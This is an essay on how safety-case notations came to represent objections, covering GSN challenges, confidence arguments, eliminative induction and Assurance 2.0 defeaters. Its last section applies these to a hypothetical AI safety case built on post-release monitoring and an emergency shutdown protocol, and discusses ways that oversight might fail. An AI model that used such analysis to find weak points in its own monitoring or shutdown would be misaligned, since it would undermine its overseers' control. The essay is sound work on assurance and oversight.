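A safety case is usually written before the system begins operating, so it relies on predictions that experience may contradict. In *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance*, Kelly and McDermid developed a method for dealing with the resulting "challenges", which may come from changed regulations, new evidence or a change in context. One of their examples is a train's warning buzzer. The safety case assumes that drivers act on it, but if it sounds too often, they may learn to cancel it without thinking. The argument that the buzzer leads to safe driving then fails, even though the buzzer still works.

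The engineer marks the challenge with a cross over the affected element or link, then follows the arrows to see what else it might affect. A challenge to a solution threatens the goals that rely on it. A challenge to context spreads further, because every goal below inherits that context. The rules deliberately include everything that *could* be affected, and the engineer decides what actually is. The engineer then repairs the argument from the top down.

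Kelly and McDermid use the example of a reactor's computerised shutdown system, which had to respond in under 5 seconds. Static analysis of the code gave a worst case of 2.7 seconds, and the slowest time in tests was 2.4. If somebody later found a flaw in the static analysis tool, the engineers would put a cross on its timing results, and the claim that the response takes less than 5 seconds would also come into question. The tests would still support that claim, with 2.6 seconds to spare, so the engineers could accept a weaker argument for a while. Kelly and McDermid prefer to rerun the analysis on a corrected tool. If the new worst case were 2.9 seconds, the engineers would change the figure and the claim above it would still hold.

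In this early work, the cross comes closest to showing an attack on the diagram. It can mark unsound evidence or a broken inference, so it covers challenges to data that Toulmin's layout left out. But it shows only where the challenge applies. The diagram doesn't represent the reason for the challenge as a claim with its own evidence, as Bex and Prakken's logic does, so nobody can answer it there. The cross is also part of a process meant to restore the argument to a "correct, consistent and complete state", though Kelly and McDermid recommend leaving notes on what changed and why the engineer judged other elements unaffected.

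### Confidence arguments and assurance deficits

In *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments* (2011), Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues divided the safety case into a safety argument and a confidence argument. The safety argument contains only claims about the system and how it controls hazards, while the confidence argument gives reasons to trust the safety argument. Bishop and colleagues at Adelard had proposed a similar second argument tree in 2004, but the 2011 method tied the confidence argument to particular places in the safety argument.

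A small black rectangle on a link, called an assurance claim point, refers the reader to the confidence argument for that link. The link may join a goal to its sub-goals, its context or a solution. The author has to show that an inference has credible support, that engineers have identified the remaining assurance deficits (gaps in knowledge that prevent complete confidence), and that those deficits are acceptable. To accept a deficit, the author argues that significant counter-evidence is sufficiently unlikely to exist, that the safety argument is not very sensitive to the gap, or both.

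Suppose the claim is that a piece of software will always return a value. In Toulmin's scheme, the rebuttal would be a condition in the world, "unless the code contains an infinite loop". The assurance deficit is that the engineers don't know whether this condition holds, because nobody has done the analysis that would find such a loop. Doing the analysis removes the deficit whatever the result. If the engineers find no loop, the claim has more support, and if they find one, they have counter-evidence. Hawkins and colleagues point out that listing deficits shows where to look for counter-evidence, a search that otherwise has no limits.

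The confidence argument for an inference largely serves the same purpose as Toulmin's backing. The claim that engineers have identified the deficits also resembles Hitchcock's requirement that a reasoner be justified in assuming that no exception applies. But the confidence argument still consists of goals with support beneath them, and counter-evidence appears only in a claim that it probably does not exist.

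The strength of such a claim depends on how hard anyone has looked. Hawkins and colleagues use the example of an insulin pump and consider whether patients might alter it, making its design documents inaccurate. They answer that patients are generally responsible and that there are no reports of tampering. The lack of reports is weak evidence unless someone would have noticed tampering and reported it. Their second answer, that the pump's own checks would very probably reveal tampering, is better because it does not depend on reports.

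### The price of a clean diagram

York had good reasons to keep objections out of the main diagram, including size. If an author splits a claim into three, then splits each new claim into three for three more levels, the diagram has 121 claims and 40 inferences (1 + 3 + 9 + 27). Adding a warrant, backing, qualifier and rebuttal to every inference would mean 160 more entries, and answering the rebuttals would add still more. Hawkins and colleagues complained that safety cases were already "rambling" because authors included anything with a possible bearing on safety. In their preliminary experience, separating out the confidence argument made the core argument smaller and clearer, though they gave no measurements.

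There is also no obvious point at which to stop. Origin Consulting notes that, in theory, somebody can always find another fact that undercuts an inductive argument, and advises reviewers to use judgement. If the developers have fixed a problem, as with the fail-silent algorithms, a regulator may care more about evidence for the fix than about the history of the fault.

A diagram that shows only the support for a claim looks the same whether its developers searched hard for exceptions or not at all. Confidence arguments can help, but Hawkins and colleagues accept that a large case may not be able to include one for every link, and suggest giving priority to the links that matter most for reducing risk. The reviewer must then trust the developers' choice of which links deserved one.

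SAM could have preserved more of this history. Wilson and colleagues wanted engineers to record enough of their reasoning to replay it later, including alternative designs and the criteria for choosing between them. They thought this would put more into the safety case than was necessary, or "perhaps desirable", for certification, so SAM let developers extract a subset of the goal structures for the regulator.

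## How counter-arguments were written back into the notations

In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a maritime patrol aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people aboard. BAE Systems had compiled a safety case for the Nimrod fleet over the previous few years. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who investigated the accident for the British government, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that the people responsible for the safety case had assumed from the outset that the aircraft was "safe anyway", because the type had flown for some 30 years. BAE had left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified. This is mainly evidence about how those people worked, and no notation would have made them finish the analysis, although one could have made the unfinished work harder to overlook.

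Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, made a more general criticism in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). She argued that engineers who have to show that a system is safe will tend to look for evidence that it is, and to interpret ambiguous evidence as support. She thought they should try to show that it is *unsafe*. Her criticism is that the task encourages confirmation bias, so it applies to a safety case in plain prose as much as to one in GSN.

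William Greenwell, John Knight, Michael Holloway and Jacob Pease surveyed general catalogues of fallacies and searched real safety arguments for examples. Their paper, *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (2006), lists fallacies for engineers with no training in logic. One is ignoring available counter-evidence, which a notation might discourage by including an element for it. Others, such as circular reasoning and ambiguous terms, have little to do with missing objections. The study did not compare notations, so it cannot show that such an element would have helped.

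There is some evidence that a change of attitude helps. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) describes an outside review of a missile defence system that uncovered a risk of inadvertent launch. A participant thought the reviewers found the risk partly because they had no strong wish to confirm that the system was safe. That is one person's opinion of one case, but it fits Leveson's diagnosis.

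### Confidence as doubts removed

At Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein (2013) developed a method that starts from the doubts about a claim. In *Eliminative Induction*, they took from Francis Bacon, by way of the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen, the idea that a claim deserves confidence only to the extent that people have eliminated reasons for doubting it. A successful test therefore supports a claim only once somebody has identified which doubt it removes.

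Goodenough and colleagues use the example of a medical device's keypad. The claim is that its markings are unambiguous, and the evidence is that experts who reviewed the design found no ambiguities and that logs from trials show no user errors. An ordinary GSN diagram would include only the claim and its support, but their "confidence map" adds rebutting, undermining and undercutting defeaters. A record of users misreading the keys would rebut the claim, and inaccurate logs would undermine the evidence. Untypical users in the trials would undercut the inference, because even accurate, error-free logs would not show that the markings are clear to everybody.

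In the map, rebutting and undercutting defeaters are clauses that begin with "unless", like Toulmin's rebuttals. Each step also has a stated inference rule, much like a warrant. But none of the paper's nine references is to Toulmin. The paper cites Pollock and later work on formal argumentation, so Toulmin's "unless" seems to have returned to safety arguments through a different branch of philosophy.

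The keypad map ends in six defeaters. The engineers have dealt with four by showing that the experts reviewed the current design and followed accepted practice, that the logs are accurate, and that there were enough trials. They have not yet shown that the users or the conditions of use were typical. Goodenough and colleagues write the resulting confidence as 4|6, read "four out of six", and call it a Baconian probability. They say it is not a fraction, so it does not mean the claim has a 67% chance of being true.

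Graydon (2016) of NASA, in *Defining Baconian Probability for Use in Assurance Argumentation*, objected that Cohen had not meant such numbers as counts. Cohen put the tests for a type of hypothesis in order, starting with the factor most likely to falsify it, and each test included all the earlier ones. A grade of 4|6 therefore meant that a hypothesis had passed the fourth test and so also the first three. The grade was a rank, and ranks cannot be added together. Cohen had considered counting the tests passed but rejected the idea, partly because one test can matter much more than another. Graydon recommended giving the new measure a different name and studying whether it was valid.

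A score of 4|6, meaning four of six doubts dismissed, can change even when the engineers have learned nothing new. If they split "atypical users" into "unusually young users" and "unusually experienced users", it becomes 4|7. If they instead add ten silly doubts and dismiss them all, 4|6 becomes 14|16.

Goodenough and colleagues had already given a partial answer in the 2013 paper. They wrote that the denominator was "not so interesting" and that the residual doubt was what mattered, since people could look at each remaining defeater and decide whether it deserved more work. This deals with the ten silly doubts, which leave the same two real ones outstanding, but not with splitting or with doubts that nobody has thought of. The list of open doubts is useful, but the number adds little to it.

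BlackBerry QNX, which makes an operating system for safety-critical products, used GSN with a probabilistic model in its assurance cases up to 2016, then switched to eliminative induction for its 2018 certification. The company thought the new case was "more honest" because engineers could question the structure of the argument as well as the evidence.

### The dashed arrow in GSN version 3

GSN got its own symbols for objections in May 2021, when the Safety-Critical Systems Club published *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard Version 3*. A volunteer working group at the club maintains the standard. The group's slides, *Goal Structuring Notation Standard Changes from Version 2 to Version 3* (2021), introduce the symbols by referring to Haddon-Cave's criticisms "about bias in safety cases".

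An author can now use an ordinary goal or solution as a challenge. A dashed line with an open arrowhead, called "challenges", runs from it to the target, which can be any element or any relationship between elements. A cross over the target means the challenge has defeated it. Kelly and McDermid had put crosses on diagrams during maintenance, but the diagram now also shows the reason for the cross and the evidence supporting that reason, and other people can answer it.

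York's braking example shows why the target of a counter-argument matters. Suppose the Mark I design has been repaired, and a new fault tree is the solution supporting the goal that no single failure leads to the hazard. A critic could add any of three counter-goals.

| Target | Counter-goal | Result if the challenge succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| The goal | One bus failure silences both enhanced algorithms and corrupts BASIC's value | The goal is false |
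| The solution | The engineers drew the fault tree for an earlier version of Mark I | The tree is not reliable evidence about this system, though the goal may be true |
| The link between them | The tree treats the failures as independent, and nobody has checked that they are | The tree may be correct as far as it goes, but it does not establish the goal |

These are a rebutting, an undermining and an undercutting attack. The standard warns that it is "all too easy" to challenge sound evidence when the fault is in what the author infers from it. If a critic attached the independence objection to the fault tree, the engineers would look for mistakes in a correct analysis.

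When several sub-goals support a goal together, GSN treats the inference as indivisible, so a critic cannot show that the sub-goals are insufficient by challenging a single arrow. The critic has to challenge a strategy instead, adding one if there isn't one already. In the 2011 standard a strategy was only an explanation, but now that critics can defeat it, it partly serves as a warrant again.

A challenge can itself be challenged. If the developers show that BASIC gets its inputs over a separate bus, they can point a second dashed arrow at the critic's first counter-goal. If this second challenge succeeds, the cross moves from the original goal to the critic's challenge and the goal is valid again, as in Verheij's example of the broken window.

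The standard does not settle how a challenge affects its target before the challenge is resolved. In its worked example, a challenge defeats its target as soon as it appears, and the target recovers only if somebody counters the challenge. But the standard also allows a process in which a challenge merely raises a doubt to be resolved later. It also leaves experts to judge how far defeat spreads through the argument. If a claim has separate support from the product, the development process and service in the field, losing the field evidence may weaken the claim without defeating it. Two competent reviewers who start with the same elements crossed out could therefore produce different diagrams.

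The vocabulary is still confusing. The guidance on challenges uses "rebuttal" for a counter-goal with an argument beneath it and "undercutting" for direct counter-evidence, regardless of what each one attacks. Other parts of the document use the words differently, and a footnote says the next version will resolve the conflict.

### Defeaters in Assurance 2.0

Adelard's side of the field went further and worked out rules for how an unanswered objection affects the rest of a case. Robin Bloomfield of Adelard and John Rushby of SRI International, a Californian research institute, set out their method in *Assurance 2.0* (2020). It builds on CAE, with its side-claims and standard blocks, and adds a systematic search for defeaters. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) notes that engineers often dealt with doubts about their own arguments only implicitly, which leaves later readers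 to think of the same doubts again.

*Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) describes a procedure for recording doubts about an argument. Anyone with a concern attaches a red oval to the relevant part of the argument. The concern can be as vague as "I think there's something missing here". The software then treats the affected claim as unsupported, along with every claim that depends on it, up to the top of the case. Somebody then has to investigate the doubt and build a sub-case for or against it.

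If the sub-case confirms the doubt, the developers must change the argument and perhaps the system, unless they can justify accepting the flaw as a minor residual risk. If the sub-case refutes the doubt, the main argument stands, and the developers can leave the refuted defeater in the file as a comment for the next person who has the same doubt.

In one example, an electrician argues that a new light is OK because the bulb, the switch and the wiring are OK, with a side-claim that nothing else matters. A defeater records the objection that these three checks are not enough, because a part that works today may soon fail. Investigation shows that the concern is reasonable, so the electrician has to define "OK" to mean that the light works now and should keep working for a stated time. The objection changes the claim itself, which a separate list of exceptions would not have done.

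This reverses Toulmin's presumption that a claim stands until someone establishes an exception. In Assurance 2.0, a claim is unsupported from the moment anyone raises a doubt until someone deals with it. If BAE's engineers had recorded each open hazard on the Nimrod as a doubt, the top claim would have remained unsupported. The rule depends on people's willingness to record their doubts.

When a doubt about a claim is justified, the method normally marks the claim as unsupported rather than false. Marking it as false requires an "exact" defeater, which states the claim's direct negation. Likewise, if sub-claim A implies claim B and A turns out to be false, the method marks B as unsupported, because B may still be true for some other reason.

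Bloomfield and colleagues also want engineers to compare a claim with its opposite when they judge evidence. One measure they recommend, from the statistician I. J. Good, is

log [P(E | C) / P(E | ¬C)]

where E is the evidence, C the claim and ¬C its negation. Take the railway brake with ten thousand successful stops on a dry track, and let C be the claim that it works on wet rails. If a brake that fails in the wet would have passed the dry trials just as easily, the two probabilities are equal and the measure is log 1, or zero. The trials are no evidence for the claim, however many there were. Bloomfield and colleagues do not insist on actual numbers, because asking the question is often enough.

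The aim of all this is an "indefeasible" case, a term that Rushby (2020) took from the theory of knowledge in *The Indefeasibility Criterion for Assurance Cases*. Only an omniscient being could know that a system is safe, so engineers have to settle for a well-justified belief. Their belief is indefeasible if they have dealt with doubts and objections so thoroughly that no credible new information would change their minds. Hitchcock's test for assuming that no exception applies is similar, but covers a single inference. An indefeasible belief is still not certain. Bloomfield and colleagues point out that the judgement may rest on a hazard analysis, which nobody can declare perfect.

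### Should the steps be deductive?

Assurance 2.0 differs from Toulmin most sharply in the form of its inferences. Bloomfield and colleagues want every step between claims to be a strict deduction, as in Adelard's building blocks. They argue that if the sub-claims only "strongly suggest" the claim above, some information that would close the gap must be missing. The author should find that information and add it, or record the gap as a residual risk and explain why it is acceptable, so that reviewers can assess it.

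York's *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* keeps to the inductive reading of Toulmin, in which support can make a safety claim highly credible but never guarantee it. On this view, a good argument normally leaves a gap, and the right response is to look for anything that might defeat the inference.

The braking system shows how far the two approaches differ. Someone following the York approach would argue from three diverse algorithms to the absence of single failures and invite challenges to that step. Someone following Rushby would add a side-claim that the algorithms fail independently, so that the conclusion follows strictly. Both would still have to find out whether a shared bus could cause all three algorithms to fail, and the form of the argument doesn't change how likely that is. Assurance 2.0 also remains inductive at its lowest level, where people judge whether the evidence is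 good enough to treat a claim as true.

Rushby has the better case when the missing condition is specific, like independence, because reviewers can check a written side-claim. His case is weaker when the side-claim is a general assurance that the author has covered every hazard. The step is then valid, but all the doubt lies in a side-claim that nobody can fully verify, so Toulmin's "presumably" would describe the conclusion more accurately.

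### Defeaters in a safety case for an AI model

Developers of advanced AI have also begun to consider safety cases, and Barrett and colleagues tried Assurance 2.0 on one. They took a published template for an "inability" argument, which claims that a model is safe because it lacks the ability to do a particular kind of harm, in this case helping people carry out cyberattacks. They expanded part of the template in CAE with invented details, so their results are about the method, not any real model.

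Nobody can test a model for types of attack that do not exist yet, so the template relies on watching for new ones after release. Barrett and colleagues add a claim that the developer can detect a new type of attack and take the model offline within seven days. Three sub-claims cover monitoring, revising the safety case and an emergency shutdown protocol, and a side-claim is that these activities follow one another without delay. The evidence for the protocol is a successful test, with another side-claim that the test represented real conditions.

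A defeater challenges this last side-claim with evidence that staff would not follow the protocol under pressure. Even if the test result is accurate, a company that can switch off its model in a drill may hesitate when doing so would drive away customers. Under the rules of Assurance 2.0, this one objection leaves the shutdown claim unsupported, then the seven-day claim, and then the claim that deploying the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk.

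Barrett and colleagues also calculated how much confidence the seven-day claim deserved. They assumed probabilities of 0.6, 0.9 and 0.8 for the three sub-claims, given their evidence. Multiplied together, these come to 0.43, and doubts about the four side-claims reduced the result to about 0.2. A more cautious method, which adds up all the doubts, gave zero. To reach 95% confidence by multiplication, with the same probability *p* for each of the seven parts, they needed

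p⁷ = 0.95, so p ≈ 0.993

and the seven parts were only a fragment of the full case. The calculation assumes that the parts are independent and that the claim needs every one of them, so a second line of argument could improve the result. Even so, few people could honestly claim 99.3% confidence about how a company will behave in an emergency.

Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, examined twelve earlier methods and found little evidence that any gave trustworthy results. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend using their own confidence figures only for comparisons, such as deciding which part of a case needs more work.

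Barrett and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to simulate a panel of 50 experts and estimate how likely the template's own defeaters were to hold up. The estimates for seven of the eight defeaters were between 62% and 73%, including 67% for the objection that developers have incentives not to shut a model down. Repeated runs produced similar answers, but this is weak support because all 50 simulated experts came from the same model and are likely to share its mistakes.

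To find defeaters, Barrett and colleagues recommend dividing the work as a law court does, an arrangement Toulmin would have recognised. The developer argues for safety as a defence lawyer argues for a client, and challengers, some from outside the company, argue the other side. Barrett and colleagues expect the opposing biases largely to cancel out. But an AI company may control both what its challengers see and whether it releases the model, whereas in court the prosecution can demand evidence and a judge decides the case.

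The procedure could not resolve one doubt, which was that the monitoring might not spot a new kind of attack within a day. Barrett and colleagues supposed that the developer wanted to accept this as a residual risk. Assurance 2.0 requires an assessment of how likely and how severe the harm would be, but the developer was relying on monitoring because nobody could foresee the new attacks, so there was nothing definite to assess. They suggest arguing instead that the surrounding systems could withstand an attack and recover from it.
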